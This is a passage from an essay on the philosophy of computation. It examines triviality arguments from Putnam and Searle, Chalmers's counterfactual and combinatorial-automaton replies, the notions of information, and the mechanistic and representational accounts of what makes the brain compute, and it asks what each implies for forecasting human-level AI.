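Searle concedes that we could discover a pattern of events in the brain that matches a computer running the text editor vi. For forecasting, this concession matters more than his conclusion that computation is observer-relative. A boulder shaped like a chair will support a sitter whether or not anyone calls it a chair. Similarly, if the brain contains a pattern of events that produces intelligent behaviour, and engineers can build a machine with the same pattern, the machine will behave intelligently whether or not we call the pattern computation. Searle's conclusion may still be a problem for psychologists who want to explain thought by citing the brain's programs.

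### Runs that did not happen

Chalmers objects that Putnam leaves out what the rock would have done if things had gone differently. Another possible objection is that a and b are unnatural, since they lump together conditions of the rock that have nothing in common. Chalmers doesn't make this objection because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

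An automaton's rules are conditional. "A is followed by B" means that if the system were in state A, however it got there, it would go to state B. Putnam shows only that each time the rock was in state a, it went to state b. Chalmers draws a comparison with gravity, which would not be a law if bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions. He thinks the rock fails to satisfy the automaton's rules in two ways.

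One failure is that the transitions that did occur were not reliable. If a dog had bumped into the rock at 12:03, the rock would have gone into complete states that belong to none of the seven collections, so Putnam's pairing would not cover them, and the rock would not have gone from a to b. The omniscient being does not help, because it has to know in advance what the surroundings will do throughout the next minute. Chalmers replies that if we may stipulate everything that acts on the rock during that minute, it is no surprise that we can deduce the rock's state then.

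The rock also fails to implement transitions that never occurred. Suppose the automaton has two more states, F and G, that alternate with each other and can't be reached from A or B. Putnam's method pairs only the states that come up, so it pairs no state of the rock with F or G. The rock therefore matches only a trace, the list of states an automaton passes through on one occasion. A videotape of someone's life would also match the trace of that life, but Chalmers does not think the videotape would be thinking.

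Putnam had anticipated this kind of objection. He answered that claims about what would have happened depend on which possible situations are most similar to the actual one, and that similarity is too vague to rely on. This is a fair worry about some counterfactual claims, but not about those Chalmers uses. Chalmers requires the system to go from a to b in all, or nearly all, situations where it is in a, so nobody has to judge which situations are most similar.

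### A clock and a dial

Chalmers goes on to show that this answer to Putnam is incomplete, because it doesn't rule out a rock that contains a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that steps reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it. Radioactive decay might serve as one. A dial is a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in, such as a set of scratches on the surface. Most physical objects probably contain both.

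Write [3,1] for the state in which the clock is on its third tick and the dial is in position 1. The automaton that alternates between A and B, and separately between F and G, then needs only this pairing:

- Odd ticks with the dial at 1 count as A, and even ticks with the dial at 1 count as B.
- Odd ticks with the dial at 2 count as F, and even ticks with the dial at 2 count as G.

If the dial is at 1, the rock runs A, B, A, B. If the dial had been at 2, it would have run F, G, F, G. Every transition is now reliable, including those that never happen, and a bump makes no difference as long as it doesn't disturb the clock or the dial. A larger automaton may need more dial positions. The only remaining problem is that the clock's last tick has no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out. He concludes that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without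 input.

He thinks the problem is that these automata have no input. An automaton without input can only follow a single sequence of states that ends in a loop, or one of a few such sequences, and a clock can do that too. People respond to input, so whatever a person did today, they would have done something else if the phone had rung.

Automata with input are harder to match, because the next state depends on both the current state and the input. Putnam accepted that a rock doesn't implement every such automaton, since it doesn't give the right outputs. He claimed only that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs, however different the automata are inside. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that take in numbers. The first always outputs 0. The second works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 whatever the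 answer. Both give the same outputs for the same inputs, but it seems absurd to say that the first machine is testing for primes.

Putnam's own construction fails here too, because it covers only the inputs that actually arrive, but Chalmers finds that it can be repaired. If the lazy machine has a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, someone can pair each of its states with the state the prime-tester would have reached after the same inputs. This pairing makes all the conditionals true. Chalmers calls the result "quite counterintuitive", but sees no way to avoid it as long as an automaton's states have no internal structure.

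This repaired result is a problem for theories of mind, because it implies that two people who behave alike must think alike if each carries a video camera and a dial. It is much less of a problem for forecasts, because it applies only to objects that already give the right output for every input, which rules out rocks. Any object that responds to everything as a competent person would is already a human-level AI by any behavioural definition.

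### Ten lamps

Chalmers's remedy is to use combinatorial state automata, whose states have parts. Each part has a value, and the rules specify how its next value depends on the current values of the parts and on any input. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must affect one another according to the rules.

A ring of ten lamps, each either on or off, is enough to show how much this requires. The lamps have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns. Under the rule, a lamp will be on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now.

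If we treat each pattern of lamps as a single undivided state, the system is an automaton with 1,024 states and no input. A rock with a clock and a dial implements it. Someone lists the patterns in the order they follow one another and labels the clock's ticks with them.

If the lamps count as parts, the rock needs ten separate regions, and someone has to sort each region's states into "on" and "off". All 1,024 patterns of "on" and "off" must be possible, and from each one, all ten regions must go to the values the rule requires, which makes 10,240 correct outcomes. A run through 100 patterns leaves at least 924 that the rock never enters, and the rock must be disposed to behave correctly in those too. The number of patterns doubles with every extra lamp, so thirty lamps have more than a billion.

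The clock no longer helps. Suppose lamp 4 had been off instead of on. Under the lamp rule, lamps 3 and 5 would then have been different at the next step, and the other eight would have been the same. If a clock drives the rock, changing region 4 has no such effect, because the clock alone determines the states of regions 3 and 5. The regions of an ordinary rock do affect each other, for example by passing on heat, but there is no reason to expect them to follow the lamp rule.

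The regions have to be separate for a similar reason. Otherwise someone could pair states of the whole rock with patterns of the ten lamps, then define "lamp 4 is on" to mean that the rock is in any state paired with one of the 512 patterns in which lamp 4 is on. They could do the same for the other nine lamps. The ten lamps would then be ten descriptions of one undivided state, and the clock and dial would again be enough.

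The one remaining way to get a trivial implementation is for every region to keep a complete record of what all the regions had been doing, so that each new state is unique and someone can label it as they please. But Chalmers calculates that storing these records would make a system with three parts triple in size at every step, so that it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. A system of ten lamps would grow tenfold at every step. He concludes that no system of this kind could exist in practice, and that probably none is physically possible.

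Chalmers does not claim to have found the right account of implementation. It bothers him that these gigantic fakes would count if they could exist, and he suspects that a further condition, perhaps that a uniform mechanism must underlie each rule, would exclude them. His account may also exclude some real computers, because many machines move data around in memory as space becomes free, so a part of the program has no fixed region. Other philosophers have added different conditions, such as that the states must represent something or that the mechanism must have computing as its function. But Chalmers's account is enough to answer Putnam, because that takes only one reasonable account on which rocks do not implement everything.

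Chalmers's account also answers Searle's claim about the wall. Even if some pattern in the wall matches one session of WordStar, the wall would almost certainly not have responded correctly if the session had gone differently. Chalmers agrees that one object can implement several automata and that observers can choose which to talk about, but they don't get to choose whether the object implements a given one.

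### Bishop's clockwork robot

The cyberneticist Mark Bishop tried to save part of Putnam's argument by making a weaker claim. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues that any open system can match what a computer does on one occasion, over a limited time, with known input.

He illustrates this with a machine that Turing described, a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a brake stops it. The brake is the input, so the wheel can take either of two paths at each tick. But if we know in advance when the brake will be on, only one path remains. Bishop's later paper uses a counter like a car's odometer, though a rock could take its place. If the brake is on for the first tick and off afterwards, then 000000 and 000001 both stand for the wheel's first position, 000002 for its second, 000003 for its third, and so on.

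Bishop then applies this to consciousness. Suppose a robot looks at a red square for a few minutes and, because of the program it is running, has an experience of red. Bishop imagines deleting, one at a time, the branches of the program that the robot does not use while it looks. The deletions do not change the states the robot passes through. By the end, the program allows only that one sequence of states, which a rock could match. If the experience faded along the way, it must have depended on parts of the program that never ran, which Bishop finds implausible. So either rocks have experiences too, or running a program is not enough to produce an experience.

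Chalmers objected that the original robot is sensitive to its input, while the final one is only a clockwork toy. Bishop replied with a case in which the link from the original robot's camera breaks and leaves a picture of a red square permanently in its memory. That robot is no longer sensitive to what is in front of it either, Bishop argues, yet its experience should be unchanged. This reply is weaker than the rest of his argument, because the damaged robot still has its whole program and would respond differently if someone put a different picture in its memory. Chalmers had already made the same point in 1996 about people who have lost their senses, whose brains would still respond to direct stimulation. But the deletion argument does not depend on the broken camera, and it remains a difficulty for anyone who thinks that programs produce experience.

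Bishop's argument is not a difficulty for a forecaster, because the robot would need the branches he deletes if the square turned blue or somebody asked it a question. Those branches may contribute nothing to its experience of red, but they give it most of its capabilities. Without them, the robot would work only if its designers knew every input beforehand, so it could not do anyone's job.

### Schweizer's defence of simple mapping

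Schweizer rejects Chalmers's conditions and keeps the simple mapping account. He answers the demand for causal connections by pointing out that the first computers were people working with pencils. He specifies a small Turing machine that adds one to a number written as a row of 1s, and works through it by hand. The tape starts as 01100, which stands for two, and ends as 01110, which stands for three. Each line shows the tape one step later, but no line causes the next. Schweizer still counts the page as an implementation because the lines follow the rules. He compares this to grading a logic exam, where he can tell that a proof is correct without knowing what caused the marks on the paper.

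Schweizer's example is less damaging than it looks, because it leaves out the person with the pencil. The page alone is a record of one run. But if an earlier line had been different, the person would have written different lines after it, so the person and the paper together satisfy Chalmers's condition. Chalmers says much the same about Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for rearranging symbols he does not understand. In his view, the man's work gives the marks on paper the right causal relations to one another.

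Schweizer has a better argument against the demand that a device would also have to behave correctly in runs that did not happen. A Turing machine can work on inputs of any length, but no physical device can. A six-digit calculator, for example, cannot add a million to a million. If it still counts as adding, then a device need only be able to do some sums, and Schweizer thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary, whether it is one sum, two or twenty trillion. He also reports that Bishop, in a 2009 paper, extended the mapping technique to cover any finite set of alternative inputs chosen in advance.

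This shows that implementing a Turing machine is a matter of degree. That is less of a problem for Chalmers, whose conditions concern automata with finitely many states. Such an automaton has a finite list of transitions, and a real device can get all of them right. The rock and the calculator also remain on different sides of the boundary, even if it is blurred. The calculator can add any of a trillion pairs of numbers, and its makers did not have to work out the sums beforehand.

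Schweizer accepts this last difference, explaining that anyone who interprets a rock as computing must already know the whole computation and fit the labels to it. To have the garden rock play chess, for example, someone would have to find good moves themselves and then attach them to the rock's states in the right order, so the rock would contribute nothing to the game. A computer, by contrast, can give us answers we did not already know. Schweizer describes this as a difference between useful and useless implementations, while Chalmers would say that the rock does not implement the chess program at all. Forecasters don't need to settle this disagreement, because labelling a rock does not enable it to do anything more.

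### What is left of the mapping reading

Whether to accept unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that everything carries out every computation, therefore depends on which account of implementation one adopts. The view follows from the simple mapping account, and Schweizer accepts it. He compares it to the countless mathematical ways to number the oxygen molecules in a volume of air, which he says nobody finds threatening. Those who find the view absurd can add Chalmers's conditions, under which only a small fraction of physical systems implement any given complicated automaton.

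The limited claim that everything computes something holds even under those conditions. Chalmers grants that every system implements an automaton with only one state, and that most systems implement one with two. A puddle, for example, has two states, liquid and frozen, and two inputs, warm weather and cold weather. Cold weather leaves it frozen and warm weather leaves it liquid, whichever it was before. The puddle would make any of these four transitions given the right state and weather, even in a winter when it never freezes, so it meets the condition about runs that did not happen as well as a turnstile does.

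So a puddle meets the mapping reading's requirement even on the strictest account in this debate. A forecaster who learned that the brain also meets it would have no reason to shift any probability from one year to another. Even if Putnam had been completely right, and every brick and laptop already implemented whatever automaton describes a human brain, none of them would be any better at doing a person's work.

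The claim that the brain is a computer gains content once someone specifies which automaton the brain implements. For example, someone might claim that the brain implements a particular automaton with billions of parts, whose interactions account for intelligent behaviour. This would be false of rocks and puddles. If true of the brain, it would also matter to a forecast, because a digital computer with enough memory can run any finite automaton whose rules its programmers know. But pairing the brain's states with an automaton's states is not enough to establish such a specific claim. That would take evidence about which parts of the brain matter and how they affect one another. Chalmers himself leaves open whether an automaton with separate, countable states can capture the brain's organisation, which he says may be continuous or even non-computable.

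## Does "information processing" say more than "computer"?

People who find "the brain is a computer" too strong often say instead that the brain processes information. Harris uses this wording in his first assumption, that intelligence is information processing. But in the most general technical sense of "information", nearly every physical object processes it. This is true even without the clever regrouping of states that Putnam needed for his rock.

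### Rain and a wet street

The general sense comes from Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs who published a theory of communication in 1948. He ignored what messages mean and measured how much uncertainty they remove. An outcome with probability p removes log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss removes 1 bit and a one-in-10,000 event removes about 13. The average over all the outcomes of a variable X is its entropy:

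H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Mutual information is the amount by which observing one variable, Y, reduces the uncertainty about another, X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone has observed Y.

Suppose that rain falls half the time, and that the street's wetness matches the weather 90% of the time, whether or not it is raining. Before anyone looks at the street, the uncertainty about rain is 1 bit. A wet street makes rain 90% likely and a dry one makes it 10% likely. In both cases the remaining uncertainty is:

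0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

So the street carries about 0.53 bits (1 − 0.469) of information about rain. The measure is symmetric, so rain carries the same amount of information about the street.

As Piccinini and Scarantino explain in *Computation and information*, mutual information is zero when two variables are statistically independent. Otherwise it is positive. If the street matched the weather only 51% of the time, it would still carry about 0.0003 bits of information about the weather. Perfect independence is rare because light, heat and gravity connect most objects on Earth.

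"Processing" adds very little if it only means that one thing changes another. Suppose it rains half the time, a street is wet or dry to match the weather 90% of the time, and a pedestrian's shoes match the street 90% of the time, whatever the weather. The shoes match the weather 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and carry about 0.32 bits about rain. Information about the rain has reached the shoes through the street, with some lost along the way. The same happens in any causal chain as long as some trace of the first event survives to the last. Critics who say that "information processing" covers any relation between things are therefore right about this sense of the phrase.

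### Information about something

Philosophers have tried to narrow the idea by asking what a signal is about. Natural information is the kind that smoke carries about fire. *Computation vs. information processing* (Piccinini and Scarantino, 2010) quotes Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition. Under it, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

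Dretske's definition says a signal carries information about something only if it makes that thing certain. This excludes a wet street that makes rain only 90% likely. It also excludes most of what happens in a brain, since neurons sometimes fire when the thing they usually respond to is absent. Some critics objected that signals in nature rarely make anything certain. Others objected that the definition mentions the receiver's knowledge, although Dretske wanted to use information to explain knowledge.

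Later theories use a weaker, probabilistic definition, under which a signal carries natural information about an event if it reliably correlates with the event and so makes it more likely. In *Information processing, computation, and cognition* (2010), Piccinini and Scarantino accept that spots can therefore carry natural information about measles in a patient who doesn't have measles. The definition still excludes coincidences, such as a die that happens to match the number of letters in the post three days running. The brain easily meets the definition, because neural activity correlates with events in the environment. The wet street also meets it, and Piccinini and Scarantino call natural information "virtually ubiquitous".

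A more demanding notion of information requires content that can be wrong. Piccinini and Scarantino call this non-natural information, or representation, and illustrate it with a bus on which three rings of the bell mean that the bus is full. If someone rings three times on a half-empty bus, the rings are false. A street that someone hosed down on a dry day isn't false in this way, because it doesn't have the function of reporting rain. The bell has its function by convention, but evolution can also provide one. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for different predators without ever having agreed on them.

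People have false beliefs, so human thought very probably involves information of this kind. Whether particular brain states represent anything is more controversial, and so is whether something has to represent in order to compute. The notion excludes streets and smoke, but it includes a fuel gauge stuck at "full".

The remaining notion is information that a system uses to control its behaviour. A fuel gauge does not use its reading this way, but a car's computer uses signals about the state of the engine to adjust the fuel injection and the ignition timing. Piccinini and Scarantino point out that the correlation between those signals and the engine's state explains why the computer succeeds. One test for this kind of information is to break the correlation. If someone scrambles the signals, the engine runs badly. A wet street is correlated with rain too, but the street works no worse if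 it stays dry when it rains.

Brains use information for control, as when a driver stops at a red light. But so do thermostats, and so do stomachs, which release more acid when food stretches their walls. The table compares the notions.

| Notion of information | Wet street | Fuel gauge | Stomach | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural, with certainty | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
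| Natural, with raised probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content that can be wrong | No | Yes | Disputed | Very probably |
| Used for control | No | Only by a driver | Yes | Yes |

### Computing without information, and the reverse

Piccinini and Scarantino show that not every computer processes information, so "the brain processes information" is not a weaker and safer version of "the brain is a computer".

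They define digital computation as the manipulation of strings of digits according to a rule, where a digit is any state the machine can reliably distinguish from others. The digits need not correlate with anything outside the machine. A computer that multiplies two numbers typed in at random carries no information about its surroundings. The digits also need not mean anything, since a computer can alphabetize nonsense words. Such a computation need not even produce Shannon information, because once the inputs and the rule are fixed, each later digit is certain and its appearance removes no uncertainty.

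Natural information is an exception, because a deterministic computer's later states always correlate with its earlier ones. But psychologists are usually interested in information about the outside world, and a computer can run without any.

A system can process information without digital computation. For example, an old thermostat made from a bending strip of metal responds to temperature, a continuous quantity, without representing it in digits. So a forecaster who knows only that the brain processes information can't conclude that it is a digital computer.

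Piccinini and Scarantino think information processing entails computation in a much broader sense, which they call generic computation. This is any process whose function is to manipulate "medium-independent" vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is medium-independent if only the differences between its values matter, not its material. The beads of an abacus are an example, because wooden and glass beads give the same sums. Generic computation includes digital computation, analog computation and whatever neurons do with their spikes, the brief electrical pulses they send each other.

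Piccinini and Scarantino say they put no restriction on what counts as processing, but generic computation requires a process with a function. A street that wets a pedestrian's shoes passes on information without having the function of doing so. So either "processing" needs a restriction that excludes the street, or some information processing is not computation even in the broad sense.

They call it a "trivial conclusion" that cognition involves generic computation, because they define generic computation broadly enough to include cognition. They consider it an open question whether cognition involves digital computation, and Piccinini thinks it probably doesn't.

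The conclusion may be less trivial than they suggest. It assumes that neural spikes matter mainly for how often they occur, and that their chemistry is irrelevant. The Brains Blog's *The case against medium independence* (2024) argues that a medium-independent process never makes the fullest use of a particular physical system. Neural tissue has to save energy, so evolution should have favoured processes that exploit its specific properties. This is a reason to expect some dependence on the medium, but an argument about what evolution should have done can't show how much, and it doesn't rule out another medium producing the same behaviour less efficiently. If the argument is right, though, "the brain processes information" doesn't guarantee that other hardware could do the same processing efficiently.

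### Epstein's empty brain

The most widely read attack on the idea is Robert Epstein's *The empty brain*, which the magazine Aeon published in May 2016. Epstein, a research psychologist, claims that people are not born with information, rules, algorithms, representations or memories, and never develop them.

He supports this with a classroom exercise in which a student draws a dollar bill from memory, then draws it again with a real bill taped to the board. In his example, an intern who had seen thousands of dollar bills drew a very poor one from memory and a much better one when she could look at the bill. Epstein concludes that her brain did not contain a stored picture, and that seeing dollar bills had changed her brain in an orderly way that let her partly relive the experience.

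Epstein's favourite example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. On the information-processing view, he says, the player estimates the force and angle of the hit, models the ball's path and runs to where it will land. In a 1995 paper, Michael McBeath and colleagues gave a simpler explanation, that the player keeps moving so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line against the background. Epstein thinks this strategy is "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms".

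Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at Waterloo, replied the next day in *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016). He pointed out that the fielder's strategy is itself an algorithm. He also pointed out that he can draw a dollar bill but not a crystal of fletcherite, a mineral he has never seen, so something in his brain must account for the difference. It need not be in a single place, because artificial neural networks spread what they store over many units.

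P. Z. Myers, who has a degree in neuroscience, argued in Freethought Blogs' *What is a "computer"?* that Epstein had confused information processing with the way a desktop computer stores files. When Myers changed his dollars in Seoul, he immediately recognised the Korean notes as money, though their colours and portraits were unfamiliar. He thinks the brain represents money through a hierarchy of associations, which a test for stored photographs would miss.

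In a conversation with Harris published as *Complexity & Stupidity* (Harris 2016), David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, conceded that the brain differs from a computer in important ways. It keeps rewiring itself, for example, and it can survive damage that would stop a laptop. But he insisted that the brain processes information in Shannon's sense. When people open their eyes, light reduces their uncertainty about what is in front of them. He cited cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve electrically, as proof that information processing is more than a metaphor.

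Krakauer also said that information is the negative of thermodynamic entropy, and Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) repeated this as his reason for thinking that brains process it. His argument is better without this claim, because it needs only the reduction of uncertainty, which does not depend on the analogy with thermodynamic entropy. The formulas for the two quantities have the same form, but Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, argues that this form only measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The probabilities can describe different things. In a gas they describe how often a molecule visits each of its possible states, while in a memory device, which must stay in one state to work, they describe someone's ignorance of which state that is.

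### How much of the dispute was about words?

Much of the disagreement was over the word "information". Epstein uses it to mean coded patterns, such as the bytes that stand for the letters of "dog", which a machine copies from one storage area to another. None of these three critics thinks the brain works like that. But Epstein accepts that someone who had never seen a dollar bill would probably have drawn something quite unlike one. The drawing therefore depends on what the artist has seen and carries mutual information about it. The fielder also uses information for control, since he must adjust his running to the ball's apparent path and would miss if he shut his eyes. His example is evidence against an internal model of the ball's flight, but not against information processing in general.

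Epstein's later theory has the same problem. *Mind and brain*, a page from his institute, AIBRT, calls the brain "a transducer, not a computer". A transducer converts signals from one form to another, as a microphone turns sound into voltage. With a better microphone, there is more mutual information between the sound and the voltage.

Shallit wins the argument over the word "computer" partly by defining it very broadly, as anything that stores and processes information. That would include a subway turnstile, whose two states record whether someone has paid. In the comments under his post, a reader mentioned a robot that walks downhill without a motor or a program, and another replied that even this robot carries out an algorithm mechanically. If so, a ball rolling down the same hill seems to carry one out too. Shallit answered that he had meant a robot that could walk wherever people do,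 which is a much better test because it depends on what the machine can do.

Epstein also points out that people once compared the mind to hydraulics, clockwork and the telegraph, and he expects the computer comparison to be abandoned as those were. Krakauer replies that some comparisons last, such as William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. The failure of earlier comparisons is a reason for caution about this one, but it can't show that this one is wrong.

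The disagreement about uploading matters most for forecasting. Epstein writes that the information-processing metaphor is invalid, so nobody will ever move a human mind into a computer. This doesn't follow, since computers can simulate storms, which don't process information in his sense either. Accepting the metaphor doesn't commit anyone to uploading either. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, calls the brain "a living information processing machine" but says people couldn't upload themselves, because a copy would be someone else.

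Epstein also makes an argument that does not depend on the metaphor. He argues that experience changes every brain differently, so a snapshot of all 86 billion neurons might be meaningless without the living body or even the person's life history. If he is right, copying a particular person would be extremely hard, but human-level AI does not require such a copy. Epstein calls it a "reasonable premise" that all computers can behave intelligently, so someone could accept everything he says about brains and still expect human-level AI within a few years.

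### Bits and forecasts

A forecaster should not change their probabilities on learning that the brain has mutual information with its surroundings, or that it carries natural information in the weaker sense. Both were practically certain already, and both are also true of streets. Dretske's stricter notion doesn't help either, because a machine could do a person's job even if it had to act on uncertain signals.

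Having content that can be wrong is a more substantial property, but computers already have it, as when a database contains a false address. Even if brains turned out not to use representations, engineers could still build machines that do.

Control comes closest to what a forecaster needs, because doing a job well largely means responding appropriately to circumstances. Cochlear implants are modest evidence here. They show that an artificial device can take over one stage of supplying information to the brain, and that the brain can use what it gets, but not that a device could replace the parts of the brain that decide what to do. A forecaster needs evidence for the simulation reading to support that further claim.

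Neuroscientists estimate how many bits neural signals carry about a stimulus. Such an estimate can be wrong, unlike the bare claim that the brain processes information, but it doesn't measure how much computing the brain does. A chess player with 32 legal moves needs only 5 bits to announce a choice, while a program may examine millions of positions before making it. A forecaster could not work out how much computation a brain needs to turn inputs into outputs from even a perfect count of the bits entering and leaving it.

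## What would show that the brain does not compute?

On the computing reading, the brain works by computing, in a sense that excludes rocks and stomachs. This is an empirical claim only if its defenders can say what a brain that did not compute would be like. The mathematical theory of computation does not help them, because it describes what automata can do without specifying which physical objects are automata. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, compares the problem to counting clouds. We can prove with number theory that 17 is prime, but we cannot use it to settle whether a photograph shows 17 clouds or 16, because it does not define where one cloud ends and another begins.

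Whether a computer can simulate an object is no test either, because computers can simulate planets, which do not compute. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, points out that scientists explain brains, but not galaxies, by the computations they perform. A good definition of computing should let us check whether scientists are right to explain brains this way.

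### Piccinini's mechanistic account

On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. He and Scarantino call this generic computation. The vehicles are physical states, such as voltages, and they do not have to represent anything. The rule can be any mapping from inputs, and perhaps internal states, to outputs, as long as it depends only on certain differences between vehicles.

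Galaxies, hurricanes and rain collecting in a pothole do not compute on this account, because they have no function. A corkscrew has a function but does not compute, because it has to produce a particular physical effect, as does Searle's carburettor. This is true even though people make corkscrews in many designs and materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The stomach does not compute either, because its function is to break down food, which is also a particular physical effect.

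Piccinini thinks the brain computes, and in a 2013 paper he and Bahar gave two reasons for treating neural spikes as medium-independent. Spikes look much the same whether light, sound or touch caused them, and a silicon circuit could produce the same patterns. On Piccinini's account, the brain would not compute if its signals worked only because of the particular chemistry of neurons, so that no pattern of differences in another material could do the same job.

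This verdict depends on counting some non-digital processes as computation. *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, a post on the Brains Blog, describes an earlier, narrower view that counts only digital computation. If the brain does not work digitally, as Piccinini suspects, then it does not compute on that view.

Maley thinks neither of the reasons from 2013 is relevant. The similarity between spikes shows that different causes can produce the same kind of signal, but it doesn't show which properties of the signal a neuron responds to. The silicon circuit shows only that a neuron's function is multiply realizable, which is also true of a corkscrew's. He finds a simpler argument in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a neuron's voltage changes as it fires. If the rule for firing depends only on voltage, neurons meet Piccinini's definition.

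Under Piccinini's account, cylinder locks also compute. A cylinder lock opens when the ridges of a key push a row of pins to the right heights, whatever the key's material, color or temperature. The lock has a function, and its rule depends only on the heights, so it meets the account's conditions for computing. Maley argues that, by the same reasoning, sprinklers, torque wrenches and bicycle gears compute too. This is a problem for the account because Piccinini himself holds that an account of computation should not include things that don't compute.

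He could exclude locks by counting only rules that are medium-independent by definition, such as those of a computer program. But nobody wrote a definition for neurons, so this would exclude brains too. A neuroscientist could stipulate one, but would then be assuming that neurons compute.

A defender of Piccinini could reply that a lock, like a corkscrew, does not compute because its job is physical. It has to keep a door shut, and a device that lit a green lamp for the right key but had no bolt would not do that. But brains have physical jobs too, such as moving limbs, so the reply needs a further condition to separate brains from locks. Piccinini and Bahar suggest one when they note that some control systems never convert their inputs into an internal medium devoted to computing. Eyes and ears make this conversion when they turn light and sound into spikes, but nothing similar happens in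 a lock. Maley points out that the official definition omits this condition, and he suspects that adding it would bring back representation, which Piccinini wanted to do without. It seems worth adding anyway, because without it the definition also covers garden sprinklers, and a forecaster would learn little from being told that the brain computes.

### Maley's moth

Maley's own account requires representation. He proposes that something computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations and responds only to the property that does the representing. Suppose a circuit represents 86 in binary, as 1010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. Changing the voltages in the right way is a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not, because its temperature does not represent anything. An analog computer might instead represent 86 as 86 volts in a single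 component.

Locks and sprinklers fail this test because Maley does not think they process representations. Identical parts can also pass in one machine and fail in another. A car's differential is a set of gears that lets the wheels on opposite sides turn at different speeds in a corner. Engineers used the same kind of gears to do arithmetic in mechanical computers. The gears compute in the computer, where their rotation represents a number, but not in the car.

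Maley's example of a nervous system that passes is the noctuid moth, which can hear the bats that hunt it. The louder the sound, the more often the moth's ear produces spikes. When the spikes are infrequent, the moth steers away from the sound. When they are very frequent, which means the bat is close, the moth flies erratically or shuts its wings. Maley concludes that spike frequency represents how close the bat is, and that the moth's neural circuits compute when they use this frequency to choose a manoeuvre. He calls the representation analog because the size of one quantity (spike frequency) represents the size of another (loudness).

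On this account, the brain does not compute if it has no representations, or if its mechanisms respond to something other than the properties that represent things. An experimenter could test this in the moth by making the nerve from its ear fire rapidly in silence. Maley's description would gain support if the moth shut its wings. If it kept flying as before, something other than spike frequency would have to explain how it escapes bats.

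Maley thinks that brains clearly pass, although he adds that neurons, like other living cells, do many things that are not computing. His evidence is that neuroscientists routinely describe brain states as representations, but he admits that they may disagree about what the word means. This is a serious difficulty, because a loose meaning might also cover James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by means of weights on a spindle that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and close a valve. The angle of their arms rises with the engine's speed and controls the valve, much as the moth's spike frequency rises with loudness and controls its wings. If this is enough for representation in the moth, it seems to be enough in the governor, which Piccinini and Bahar regard as a control system and not a computer. Piccinini and Scarantino require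 that a representation can be wrong, but this may not separate the moth from the governor. A moth that dives to escape a recording of a bat seems to have made a mistake, but a governor with a slipping drive belt might seem to have made one too.

There is also some evidence that brains do not meet the condition about mechanisms. Mazviita Chirimuuta, the philosopher who argued against medium independence on The Brains Blog, describes it in a later paper, *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). Spikes usually take effect by releasing chemicals where neurons meet, and each neuron has a whole set of chemical sensors. If a neuron's response depends on its chemistry as well as on the spikes that reach it, the neuron does not respond to spike frequency alone. Maley could answer that the chemicals are representations too. The brain would then still compute, but a description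 only in terms of spikes would leave out part of the computation.

### The robust mapping account

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Piccinini and Neal Anderson propose a stricter test for when a physical system implements a computation. They call it the robust mapping account. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, sets out the conditions they discuss:

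- **Mapping:** At least some of the system's physical states map onto states of the computation, and the physical laws that govern the system generate the computation's behaviour.
- **Lawful steps:** Every step of the computation corresponds to at least one lawful physical change.
- **Equal information:** The physical states carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states they map onto.
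- **Usability:** Someone could use the system to compute.

A description is weak if it meets only the mapping and lawful-steps conditions, robust if it also meets the equal-information condition, and strong if the system is usable as well. A robust description is enough for implementation, so a brain can compute even if nobody could use it as a calculator.

The most important condition is equal information, which requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information as the computational state it is mapped to. A subway turnstile is locked when its arm is blocked, and no one can tell from the blocked arm whether ten people or a thousand have gone through. Suppose another object has no arm but keeps a complete record of every coin and every push. Someone could label each possible record "locked" or "unlocked" so that the labels followed the turnstile's rules. But each record would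 also show how many people had gone through, which the state "locked" does not, so the physical states would carry too much information. They would carry too little if the same physical state could occur both when the turnstile was locked and when it was unlocked. Scratches on a real turnstile may also hold a trace of its history, but they don't violate the condition, because the mapping uses only the arm.

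Anderson and Piccinini use this condition to exclude the arbitrary groupings of states that triviality arguments depend on. Their account is stricter than Chalmers's, on which even a puddle implements a simple automaton. They conclude that some physical systems implement no computation.

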